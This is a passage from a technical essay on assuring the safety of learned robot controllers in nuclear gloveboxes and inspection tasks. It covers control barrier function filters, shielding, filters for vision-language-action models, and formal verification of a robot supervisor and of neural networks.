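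The robot can avoid some of these situations by planning its fallback before it needs one. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does this for a drone that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. If a monitor flags the network as unreliable, the drone lands. During normal flight, the controller makes only the adjustments needed to ensure that a safe recovery is always possible. A glovebox arm could follow a similar rule, lifting a container only when there is an empty place to put it down and reaching through a port only when the way back is clear.

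As it moves, an arm can also store a safe trajectory to fall back on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes systems that can return at any time to the most recent trajectory they have calculated to be safe. For an arm, this might mean retracing its path, which was clear a moment ago. Retracing is reasonable after a missed grasp, but a poor choice if a glove has swung into the path or the pipe has turned in the gripper.

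The right fallback depends on the fault. If only the policy has failed, the motors, joint sensors and baseline controller still work, so the arm can put down its load and retreat, or an operator can take over by teleoperation. If a joint sensor has failed, retreating may drive the arm into a glove, so it is safer to hold still. If a brake will not release, as happened at Fukushima in July 2026, no software can move that joint. Engineers then need a mechanical means of recovery, such as an attachment point that lets a second machine pull the arm clear. Otherwise, someone will have to go in to retrieve it.

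## Mathematical limits on the robot's motion

A safety filter corrects unsafe commands, whereas the glovebox monitor in the last section only blocks them. At each control step, the filter checks whether the movement commanded by the learned policy would keep the robot inside a set of safe states. If not, it sends the motors the nearest movement that would. The filter does not depend on the policy, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out, so engineers can retrain the policy without redoing the filter's mathematics.

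### The nearest safe movement

Engineers first choose a function *h*(*x*) of the robot's state *x* that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. For example, if an arm's gripper has to stay at least 5 centimetres from a glovebox window, and *d* is the distance between them in metres, then *h* = *d* − 0.05.

The filter has to keep *h* from falling below zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. It requires only that *h* is not decreasing at the moment it equals zero. An arm could meet that requirement by racing to the edge and stopping instantly, which no real arm can do. Some later methods required that *h* never decrease at all, but then the arm could never move closer to the window than it already was. The modern condition lies between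 the two:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The value of *h* may fall quickly when it is large but only slowly near the edge, and it must not fall at the edge. If every state has at least one available command that satisfies the condition, *h* is a control barrier function.

The proof that this keeps the robot safe is short. The derivative of e^(αt)·h is e^(αt)·(dh/dt + αh), and the condition keeps the bracket at zero or above. The product e^(αt)·h therefore never decreases, which means that

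h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero, so a robot that starts inside the safe set stays there. If a disturbance pushes the robot outside, *h* becomes negative, and the same inequality brings the robot back towards the edge.

The filter enforces the condition by solving a small optimisation problem at each step. If u_π is the velocity that the policy commands, the filter finds the velocity *u* that solves

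minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to ∇h(x)·u ≥ −αh(x)

The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which *h* increases fastest, so ∇h·u is the rate at which the movement changes *h*. If the policy's command satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it removes just enough of the movement towards the hazard to satisfy the constraint.

In the window example, an arm approaching at speed *v* reduces *d* at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α(*d* − 0.05). With α = 2 per second and the gripper 0.25 metres from the glass, the highest allowed speed is 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 metres per second. If the policy commands 0.6, the filter reduces it to 0.4. If the policy also commands 0.3 metres per second along the glass, the filter leaves that unchanged, because moving along the glass has no effect on *h*.

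The filter begins to act when the gripper is 35 centimetres from the glass, where the speed limit is 0.6 metres per second. If the policy keeps commanding that speed, the arm slows smoothly and approaches the 5-centimetre line without crossing it. One second after passing the 25-centimetre point, the gripper is about 7.7 centimetres from the glass.

### When the measured distance is wrong

This result depends on an accurate measurement of *d*. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.03 metres, the filter allows a speed of 2(*d* + 0.03 − 0.05), or 2(*d* − 0.02), and the arm can settle 2 centimetres from the glass. The filter would record a distance of 5 centimetres and no violation.

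| True distance to the glass | Speed limit, accurate sensor | Speed limit, sensor reads 0.03 m too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0 | 0.06 m/s |
| 0.02 m | must retreat at 0.06 m/s | 0 |

Adding the largest possible sensor error to the margin fixes this problem, so that *h* equals the measured distance minus 0.08. With the same sensor error, the speed limit becomes 2(*d* − 0.05) again, and the arm stops 5 centimetres from the glass as intended. The extra margin reduces the working space. If the sensor can also read up to 0.03 metres too low, the arm may stop as far as 11 centimetres from the glass.

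*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) extends this repair to positions estimated by a learned component. For a flat window, its condition gives exactly the margin above. For a curved or folded surface such as a glove, an error in position also affects which direction leads away from the surface, so the margin grows with the commanded speed. Dean, Taylor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, not a robot arm.

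Engineers can also leave the filter unchanged and calculate how far past the boundary the robot can stray. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a somewhat larger set. In the example, that larger set ends 2 centimetres from the glass. If that clearance is acceptable, the engineers can keep the original boundary.

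Both approaches need a trustworthy bound on the error. Engineers can get one for the window because it does not move, so they can measure its position once and calculate *d* from the arm's joint sensors, without a camera or a neural network. The robot needs a camera to locate a loose glove, and no margin can compensate if the network fails to recognise the glove. Conformal prediction could supply a statistical bound from past measurements, but the bound would hold only in conditions similar to those of the measurements.

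### What other methods guarantee

Reachability analysis calculates the entire safe set, whereas a barrier function may describe only part of it. The usual method divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the unsafe ones to find every state from which no command can prevent a violation. The remaining states form the largest set in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, provided that the model of the robot and the assumed limits on disturbances are correct.

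In the window example, an arm that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.18 metres to stop from 0.6 metres per second. At *d* = 0.25 it has 0.20 metres before the 5-centimetre line, so a filter based on reachability would allow the full speed, while the barrier filter cuts it to 0.4 metres per second. The reachability filter interferes less often but more abruptly, because it can wait until *d* = 0.23 and then brake as hard as possible.

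The size of the grid makes this method impractical for a whole arm. Seven joints have seven angles and seven speeds, and even ten grid values for each would give 100 trillion states. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) describes barrier functions as a way to avoid this computation, though the resulting safe set may be smaller. It also describes predictive safety filters, which plan a short way ahead while the robot runs. These define the safe set implicitly as the states from which a safe plan exists, so nobody has to calculate the whole set in advance.

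Shielding applies a similar idea to discrete decisions, such as whether to open a door or release an object. Engineers describe the task as a finite set of states and mark the forbidden ones, for example "both doors of the transfer port are open". A computer then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, repeating this until it finds no more. While the robot works, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

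A shield can therefore block an action well before the danger arises. If engineers forbid holding a leaking can with nowhere to put it, the shield will stop the arm from lifting the can while every tray is full. A description with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, few enough for a computer to check. The guarantee covers every run, but only while the state recorded in the software matches the real glovebox.

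Constrained reinforcement learning works during training instead of while the robot runs. The training algorithm looks for a policy that solves

maximise E[Σγᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σγᵗcₜ] ≤ C

where cₜ is the harm done at step *t* and *C* is the limit on its expected total. Because the limit applies to an average, it gives no guarantee for a single run. Suppose the cost is 1 for each torn glove and the limit is 0.01 per task. A policy that tears one glove in every hundred tasks meets the limit (ignoring the small effect of γ), and at 50 tasks a day it would tear a glove every two days. The average also covers only the conditions in training. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, note that SafeVLA, which trains a vision-language-action model in this way, imposes no hard constraint when the robot meets something outside its training scenarios.

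Such training is still useful because it reduces how often the policy commands a dangerous movement and has to be corrected. But it cannot replace a check on the command itself. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument for adding a filter to an existing model, and also argues that retraining is expensive.

### Filters around vision-language-action models

Hu and colleagues added a barrier filter, called AEGIS, to π0.5, a successor to the π0 model used in the LIBERO-Plus tests. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the one object the arm is most likely to hit. A detector finds the object in the image, and depth measurements give its position. The software then fits one ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's hand, and the filter keeps the two apart. This calculation adds about a third of a millisecond to each step.

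The researchers tested the filter in 1,600 runs of 16 simulated LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. It raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Task success also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, because an arm that knocks something over often blocks its own way to the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the system perceives the scene accurately and the ellipsoids enclose both objects. Yet even in a simulator, nearly a third of the filtered runs had a collision. The assumptions often failed because the model named the wrong obstacle, or the software misplaced it or discarded so many depth points that the ellipsoid was too small. In other runs, a part of the arm that the filter did not guard hit something.

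The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) uses five ellipsoids to extend the protection to the wrist and forearm, and it tracks the hazard as it moves. In simulated runs, mostly with moving hazards, the collision rate fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent, and task success stayed about the same. Better perception would remove only some of the remaining collisions. In one test condition, the rate fell from 46.0 to 22.4 per cent when the filter used camera images, and to 18.4 per cent when it received the hazard's exact shape and motion. Agarwal lists other approximations that weaken the guarantee, including the filter's estimate of how the forearm will move when the hand does.

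Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their software builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and solves Poisson's equation on it, which gives a function *h* that is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in the free space between them. The filter then applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object. On the obstacle tasks that Hu and colleagues designed, the filter raised the collision-free rate from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent. Without the points on the held object, the rate was 76.7 per cent.

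The table compares each policy with and without a filter. The teams count collisions differently, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

| Test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, with filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulated | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal, simulated | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
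| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulated | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm, sponge task with π0.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS under their own rules. It completed 68.1 per cent of tasks, more than their own filter did, but collided in 27.0 per cent of runs, about three times as often. The two filters succeeded without a collision in almost the same share of runs, at 54.4 and 52.1 per cent. In a glovebox, the filter with fewer collisions would usually be the better choice if an unfinished task leaves the arm in a harmless position.

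Huang and colleagues showed that a filter can greatly reduce how often a robot completes its task. They placed an obstacle on the direct path in every run, so the unfiltered arm always hit it. The filter prevented every collision in 240 runs with familiar obstacles, across two tasks, two models and three sets of training data. A true collision rate of about 1 in 80 could still produce that result by chance, but even that rate would be far lower than the simulated ones. With ordinary training, however, π0.5 completed only 5 per cent of its filtered runs on each task, because the filter pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations had never covered and the policy could not recover from them.

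They largely solved this by varying the demonstrations. Instead of 150 extra demonstrations of the ordinary movement, operators recorded 150 that followed curved paths or paths shifted left or right, with no obstacle present. The success rate with the filter rose to 65 per cent on the sponge task and 75 per cent on a drawer task. Demonstrations that went around real obstacles raised these rates to 75 and 90 per cent.

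The better demonstrations could not replace the filter. When the team switched the filter off for the sponge task, the policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80 per cent of runs with familiar obstacles and 50 per cent with unfamiliar ones. The figures for the policy trained on avoiding obstacles were 65 and 35 per cent. For a nuclear operator, the lesson is to plan the filter before collecting demonstrations, because its corrections determine which positions the policy has to handle.

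### When no movement is allowed

The barrier condition assumes that the arm can carry out the corrected command, but its motors may not be able to. As the arm slows along the allowed curve, it must decelerate at α times its speed. With α = 2 and a speed of 0.4 metres per second, the required deceleration is 0.8 metres per second squared. Hu and colleagues and Agarwal both use α = 10, which in our example lets an arm keep moving at 0.6 metres per second until it is 11 centimetres from the glass. An arm that could brake at only 1 metre per second squared would then hit the window at about 0.37 metres per second, even though the filter had commanded it to slow down. Engineers therefore have to choose α to suit how hard the arm can brake, or include the braking distance in *h*.

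Constraints can also conflict. If nothing else moves and the arm is inside every limit, standing still is always allowed, because *h* does not change. When a hazard moves, standing still may no longer be allowed. Suppose two loose gloves swing towards the arm from either side at 0.1 metres per second, and the arm is 2 centimetres inside the limit for each. With α = 2, the constraint for the left glove requires the arm to move right at 0.06 metres per second or faster, and the constraint for the right glove requires it to move left at least that fast. No command satisfies both, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

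Designers have to decide what the robot does when the safety filter finds no solution. Agarwal's software executes the policy's original command and records that it did so. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but in a glovebox it would remove the protection when the arm is closest to two gloves. Dean and colleagues describe a common alternative, which lets the filter break the constraint by a small amount at a heavy penalty. This always gives an answer, but the answer may be unsafe. A prepared fallback, such as the baseline controller in a Simplex system, would be better, but engineers have to show that it works from the states in which the filter fails.

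Engineers can rule out some of these conflicts in advance. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that identify a region in which a solution always exists, even with limits on the actuators. The tests apply to linear systems with flat safety boundaries. A robot arm is not linear, so an engineer could use them only for a simplified model of it.

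A filter that always has a solution can still leave the arm stuck. If a post stands directly between the gripper and the container, the policy commands the arm forward, the filter removes the forward motion, and the arm stops. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points and cycles in which the robot repeats the same movement forever. Wilkinson and colleagues saw related failures, particularly when the arm was holding something and needed a longer detour than the policy had planned.

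In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of runs that ended with neither a collision nor a finished task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent when the filter guarded the whole forearm. An operator could finish many of these jobs by teleoperation. Whenever someone has to go in to free the arm, though, the filter will have prevented a collision but caused that person to receive a radiation dose.

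### Unknown loads and deliberate contact

The load affects both the braking and the geometry. If a heavy container halves the deceleration an arm can achieve, stopping from 0.6 metres per second takes 36 centimetres instead of 18. Engineers can choose α for the heaviest permitted load, which slows every other movement, or weigh each item before the arm moves it far.

The shape of the load is harder to account for, because a pipe can project well beyond the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues draw a box around the object, enlarge it by the distance the object might slip, and trim it where the sensors detect empty space. Their proof holds as long as the object stays inside the trimmed box. If a 30-centimetre pipe held at one end turns 20 degrees in the gripper, its far end moves about 10 centimetres, so the allowance for slipping would have to be large.

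Handling also requires contact, which these filters treat as a violation. Wilkinson and colleagues let the arm touch the target object and the place where it belongs by deleting both from the map, so the filter no longer protects them. Agarwal limits the method to objects the arm should never touch and says tasks with deliberate contact need other constraints.

A filter can limit force by setting *h* = *F*_max − *F*, where *F* is the measured force, but stiff materials leave little time to react. If the force rises by 100 newtons for each millimetre of travel, a tool moving at 10 millimetres per second adds 20 newtons in a 20-millisecond control step. If the measured force is 90 newtons and the limit is 100, the force could exceed the limit before the filter's next check. Cutting a pipe therefore needs slow movement, some give in the tool or a faster force controller.

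### Harms that distance does not measure

A robot can put intermediate-level waste in a container for low-level waste, or open its gripper too early, without breaking any limit on distance, speed or force. The filters above don't prevent the gripper from opening early because they correct the arm's movement but don't change the gripper command. To prevent such harms, engineers need an *h* that measures something other than distance.

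One approach is to learn *h* from data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) does this for spills, which are hard to describe with equations. Its filter uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how each action will change the scene. On a real arm, the unfiltered policy lifted a bag and spilled its contents every time. A filter that switched control only at the edge of the safe set kept the bag low but hardly let the arm move it along the table. The learned barrier is designed to correct the policy more gradually.

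The proof at the start of this section is not enough on its own for a learned *h*. It shows that *h* stays above zero, but the network could give a positive value to a bag that is about to spill. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes an industrial filter whose exact version guarantees that the system respects its limits under bounded disturbances. That guarantee does not extend to the learned approximation offered for faster computation.

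Other researchers derive the constraint from language. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses a large language model to suggest common-sense rules for the objects in a scene, such as not carrying a cup of water above a laptop. The software turns each rule into a region, and an ordinary barrier filter keeps the arm out of it. This approach is still new, and *From Words to Safety* (2025), which applies it to mobile robots, counts only a handful of earlier attempts to derive explicit safety constraints from language.

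*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one filter that accepts written constraints. In block-stacking tests, the filter usually guided the arm to the cube specified by the constraint. It also kept the arm away from a named obstacle while allowing it to touch a harmless object in the same scene. The arm completed the full stack in the right order much less often, and many of the failures to do so came after the filter had guided it to the correct cube.

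The weak point is matching words to objects. In 6 of 624 runs in one of Agarwal's tests, the language model gave a plausible but wrong description of the hazard, and the filter protected a different object. The mistake was not visible in the overall collision rate. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) concludes more generally that setting up a controller through natural language gives up the formal guarantees of classical methods. Nobody can prove that the filter's constraint is the right one, even though the filter can still enforce it exactly.

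A shield with a fixed rule looks more promising than either approach for preventing the robot from putting an item in the wrong container. The rule could forbid the gripper to open above the low-level container unless a radiation monitor has measured the item below a set threshold. It would not need a learned *h* or a language model, and engineers could check it in every state of the finite description. They would still have to show that the reading came from the item in the gripper rather than the heap beside it.

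## Proving properties of robot software and neural networks

A shield relies on a computer's check of every state in a finite description of the task. Engineers can apply the same kind of exhaustive reasoning to monitors and other robot software before they switch the robot on. Tests show only how the software behaved in the situations someone tried, whereas a formal proof establishes that a stated property holds in every behaviour of a mathematical model of the software. A correct proof can still be useless if the property omits the danger or the model omits something that matters in the real machine.

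### Model checking and deductive proof

In model checking, a computer explores every state that the model can reach and looks for one that breaks the property. Suppose a hot cell has a transfer port with two doors, and each door can be open, closing, closed or opening, so the pair has 16 possible states. The property is that at least one door is always closed. The model checker starts with both doors closed and follows every possible command from each state it finds until there are no new ones. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it returns the sequence of commands that led there, so the engineer can see what to correct. The main limit is the number of states, because twenty devices with four states each have about a trillion combinations.

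Deductive verification derives the property from a description of the software by logical steps, without listing the states. For example, a speed limiter might output the smaller of the commanded speed and 250 millimetres per second. The smaller of two numbers is never greater than either of them, so the output never exceeds 250, whatever the command. In larger programs, an engineer writes down what must be true before and after each part runs, and a tool tries to derive the second from the first. If the tool fails, the program may be wrong, or the tool may need an extra hint.

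### A proved supervisor for an inspection robot

The nuclear inspection robot proposed by Taylor and Benjumea has a rule-based safety function alongside its ordinary control system. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a prototype of this design and used both kinds of proof on it. The prototype was a Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled robot, fitted with a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light.

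The prototype uses a standard, unverified navigation package to plan the robot's path and output velocity commands. The package estimates the robot's position probabilistically, so sensor noise or a localisation error can occasionally make it command an unsafe movement. It is conventional rather than learned, but the supervisor treats it as a black box and could supervise a learned controller in the same way.

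The supervisor is a small program written in Gwendolen, a language for software that stores facts and applies rules to them. Its single rule is that when the stored facts include "too close", it sends a stop signal and adds the fact "stopped". Another program, the interceptor, sits between the navigation package and the motors. It normally passes velocity commands on unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero.

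The written requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The researchers entered it in a restricted form of English, and a tool called FRET translated it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G(too_close → F stopped)

G means "at every moment" and F means "at that moment or later", so the formula requires that whenever the robot is too close, it eventually stops. The model checker explored the supervisor's possible behaviours and confirmed the property.

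The formula uses "eventually" in place of "immediately" because this model checker can't handle explicit times, so a robot that stopped an hour later would still satisfy the formula. The difference matters at such short range, since a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second before braking. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave real-time verification to future work.

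The property also concerns the supervisor's stored facts, not the robot's physical movement. The rule adds "stopped" after sending the signal, without measuring whether the robot is standing still. A reviewer should also check the artificial environment used for the proof. The code printed in the paper supplies "stopped" at random but has no line that supplies "too close". If "too close" never occurred during the check, the formula would be true of any program, because it only requires something to happen after that event.

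The researchers used deductive verification for the interceptor. They rewrote its core logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, which automatically proved that the output is zero whenever a stop is in force and otherwise equals the incoming command. The proof covers every possible command, but only for the Dafny version, and the real interceptor is a separate Python program. According to the paper, the Python program resumes normal driving once it no longer receives stop signals, whereas the Dafny version's stop flag changes only when a new message arrives. The proof therefore doesn't show what happens if the connection between the programs fails while the robot is beside an obstacle.

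### What the trials added

The researchers then ran the whole system in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory. The robot's mission was to visit three inspection points and return to the start. In simulation, the supervisor stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the navigation package to keep its paths away from unsafe areas, and the supervisor still intervened several times after that. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. Benjumea and colleagues do not report the number of runs or stops, so the trials can't support an estimate of how often the supervisor would fail.

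The table follows the chain of events from an obstacle to a stationary robot and gives the evidence for each step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The LiDAR detects the obstacle, and software records "too close" | Trials only |
| The supervisor responds by sending a stop signal | Model check, with no time limit |
| The signal reaches the interceptor | Trials only |
| The interceptor replaces the command with zero velocity | Deductive proof of a simplified copy |
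| The wheels stop before the robot hits the obstacle | Trials only |

The unproved steps include all the sensor processing and the Robot Operating System, the middleware that carries messages between the programs. Engineers can easily make mistakes in them. For example, the supervisor's code compares the shortest LiDAR reading with 5 centimetres, but a LiDAR measures from its own position. If the sensor sat 20 centimetres behind the robot's front edge and no other software corrected for this, the robot would hit a wall before the reading fell that low. The robot did stop in the trials, but both proofs would hold even if it hadn't.

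The prototype's two subsystems also share a computer and a LiDAR, although the design specifies separate ones. A dirty LiDAR could therefore give bad data to both the navigation package and the supervisor. Benjumea and colleagues add that stopping may not be safe if the robot is in a hazardous place. They also say that British site operators or regulators would have to accept the proof tools before anyone relied on them.

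### Bounding the output of a neural network

The supervisor was easy to model check because it has one readable rule. A neural network has none, but it is a mathematical function, so a computer can try to prove limits on its output. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and a verification tool looks for any of those inputs that produces a forbidden output. If the tool proves that there are none, the proof covers every input in the set, including those nobody tested.

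The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a lowest and highest value for each quantity in the network. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and part of the network calculates *x* − *x*. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. It therefore gives a range from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This range contains the true answer, but its entire width is overestimation. The same thing happens throughout a real network because each input affects many neurons, whose outputs the next layer adds and subtracts. The overestimation can therefore grow with every layer.

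Tighter methods track how each quantity depends on the inputs. For example, the zonotope method writes the input as *x* = 0.5 + 0.1*e*, where *e* ranges from −1 to 1. Subtracting this expression from itself gives exactly 0. Linear bound propagation similarly keeps the limits as formulas in the inputs and inserts numbers only at the end.

These methods are exact for addition and subtraction, but most networks also contain bends. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs max(0, *z*), which is zero when *z* is negative and equal to *z* otherwise. Suppose a small network calculates

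y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x)

For *x* between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest possible *y* is 0.1. Interval arithmetic finds that each term can reach 0.1 and adds these maximums to get an upper bound of 0.2. Linear bound propagation draws a straight line above each term, which limits the first to at most 0.5(*x* − 0.4) and the second to at most 0.5(0.6 − *x*). When the tool adds these limits, *x* cancels and the bound is 0.1. If the requirement were that *y* stays below 0.15, the linear method would prove it, while the interval bound would be too loose to show whether the network meets it.

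The straight-line bounds are also loose in larger networks, so tools use branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. Splitting the range of *x* at 0.5 reduces the interval bound on *x* − *x* from ±0.2 to ±0.1, and four equal pieces reduce it to ±0.05. This works well with a few inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image would create 2³⁰⁷² cases, a number with 925 digits. For images, tools mostly split on whether individual neurons are on or off, but the number of cases can still double with each neuron split.

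### What the tools can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how well these methods now perform in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 138 million. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

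The high overall score covers very different kinds of problem, as four of the test sets show.

| Test set | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve, control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety condition holds throughout the allowed range of states | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The network gives suitable turn advice across whole ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
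| MetaRoom, indoor robot vision | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | The label stays correct when the camera moves very slightly | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | The label stays correct when the pixels change slightly | 160 of 200 |

The small networks have properties that an engineer would recognise as safety requirements, but the properties of the large ones are much weaker. In MetaRoom, a typical camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas the camera changes that made vision-language-action models fail in the LIBERO-Plus tests were tens of degrees. The 138-million-parameter network is an image classifier, and its properties concern changes to a chosen picture that affect between one and all 150,528 input values. No test set contains a property such as "the network finds the pipe".

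Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may then make more mistakes. The competition included six image classifiers trained this way. One labelled 57 per cent of small photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35 per cent that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 3 per cent of the brightness range. A classifier with these results would be a poor way to decide whether part of an image shows a glove.

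The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, even though its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A nuclear assessor would want more than a good competition record from any of them. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to output a proof that a simpler program could check.

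Current robot policies are far larger than any network in the competition. OpenVLA, the model on which OpenVLA-OFT is based, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as the largest competition network. Architecture can also be an obstacle. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), many tools accept only fairly shallow networks built from simple neurons such as ReLUs. A proof about one output would also not establish that a whole movement is safe, because each action changes the next image the policy receives.

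### Verifying a small part of a large policy

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids the size problem by splitting the policy into two parts. A large model processes the camera images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers to a small network with only two layers of 32 neurons. The small network also receives simple safety-sensor readings, such as LiDAR distances, and chooses the final action.

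The researchers verify only the small network. They require its action to be safe for every list of numbers the large model could send, so the result holds even if the large model has misread the scene completely. The large model can therefore influence the robot's movement without being part of the proof.

Verification rarely covers all possible inputs, so one team's tool identifies a certified region, and a shield checks the robot's actions outside it. With this shield, the robots had no safety violations in three simulated navigation settings. The team also transferred one of the policies to a physical robot without retraining.

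The certificate is weaker than an ordinary proof because it guarantees, with a chosen probability, only that unsafe inputs make up no more than a small share ρ of the certified region. If ρ is 0.001 and the robot encounters all inputs in the region equally often, it would act unsafely in at most 0.1 per cent of steps there. But robots encounter some inputs more often than others. An arm that works beside the same glove all day could encounter some inputs 100 times as often as it would under even use, which would raise the guaranteed limit to 10 per cent.

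The approach also needs safety requirements that a few trusted sensors can measure. Navigation meets this condition because Corsi and colleagues can define a collision using distance readings. A glovebox arm would need an equally simple measurement of the gap between a held pipe and a loose glove, but its designers have no such measurement.

### Combining proof, simulation and trials

Each kind of evidence leaves gaps, so researchers have tried using several kinds to check one another. In corroborative verification, engineers examine the same system by formal proof, simulation and physical experiment, and use the findings from each to correct the models or requirements in the others. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), an international workshop report, applies the term to a study in which a robot hands table legs to a person. The robot should release a leg only when the person's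 gaze, hand position and grip pressure are right.

The workshop report also covers the nuclear inspection robot, listing model checking of the program, simulation and runtime verification (checking a property while the system runs). *Safe-ROS* follows the corroborative approach and adds the deductive proof and the laboratory trials. The benefit of this approach was clearest when the simulation showed how often the supervisor had to intervene. The model check could not have shown this, because it established only that the supervisor responds, not how often the navigation package would make a response necessary.

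If laboratory measurements showed that the robot sometimes rolled 8 centimetres before stopping, a 5-centimetre limit would be too short. Engineers could then raise the limit, add the measured delay to the model, and repeat the proof with a tool that handles time. The proof can also guide the trials. The model check depends on "too close" appearing whenever an obstacle is near, so the trials should concentrate on obstacles that a LiDAR may miss, such as glass, thin cables and objects below the laser's line of sight.

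A study of a robot arm for removing space debris gives some evidence that this works. The researchers wrote 20 requirements, proved some properties in Dafny, and added monitors to both a simulation and a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults that the team injected. The physical tests also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

There is no settled method for combining such results. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* raises the question of whether different techniques applied to one system are verifying the same property. In *Safe-ROS*, the techniques addressed different properties. The model check was about stored facts, the Dafny proof was about velocity commands, and the trials were about the distance between a robot and a barrel. These results support one another only if the steps that connect them also work. The workshop report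 suggests writing down what each component assumes and guarantees, so that engineers can check whether one component's guarantees satisfy the next one's assumptions. It still lists acceptable assurance for the nuclear robot as an open problem.

### Whether a small proof is worth having

One objection is that all these proofs are about models, so they may do little to reduce the hazards in the plant itself. Suppose the LiDAR misses 10 in every 10,000 obstacles, and errors in the supervisor's logic would cause it to miss one more. Proving the logic correct would reduce the misses from about 11 to 10. Engineers might achieve more by spending the same effort on a better sensor.

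The supervisor should be compared with the system it supervises. If an unverified navigation package heads for an obstacle on one trip in 100, and the supervisor fails on one in 1,000 of those occasions, the robot hits something on one trip in 100,000. The supervisor makes collisions 1,000 times rarer in this example, even though its sensor is imperfect. However, the calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. If the package heads for the obstacle because the shared LiDAR has missed it, the supervisor will miss it too, and the proof will not prevent the collision.

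I find the reply convincing when the supervisor has its own sensor and its response leads to a safe state. Even then, the proof contributes little if the rule is very simple. Benjumea and colleagues concede that a hardware cut-off could replace their current supervisor. They expect formal methods to matter more for responses that a cut-off cannot perform, such as driving the robot back to a door.

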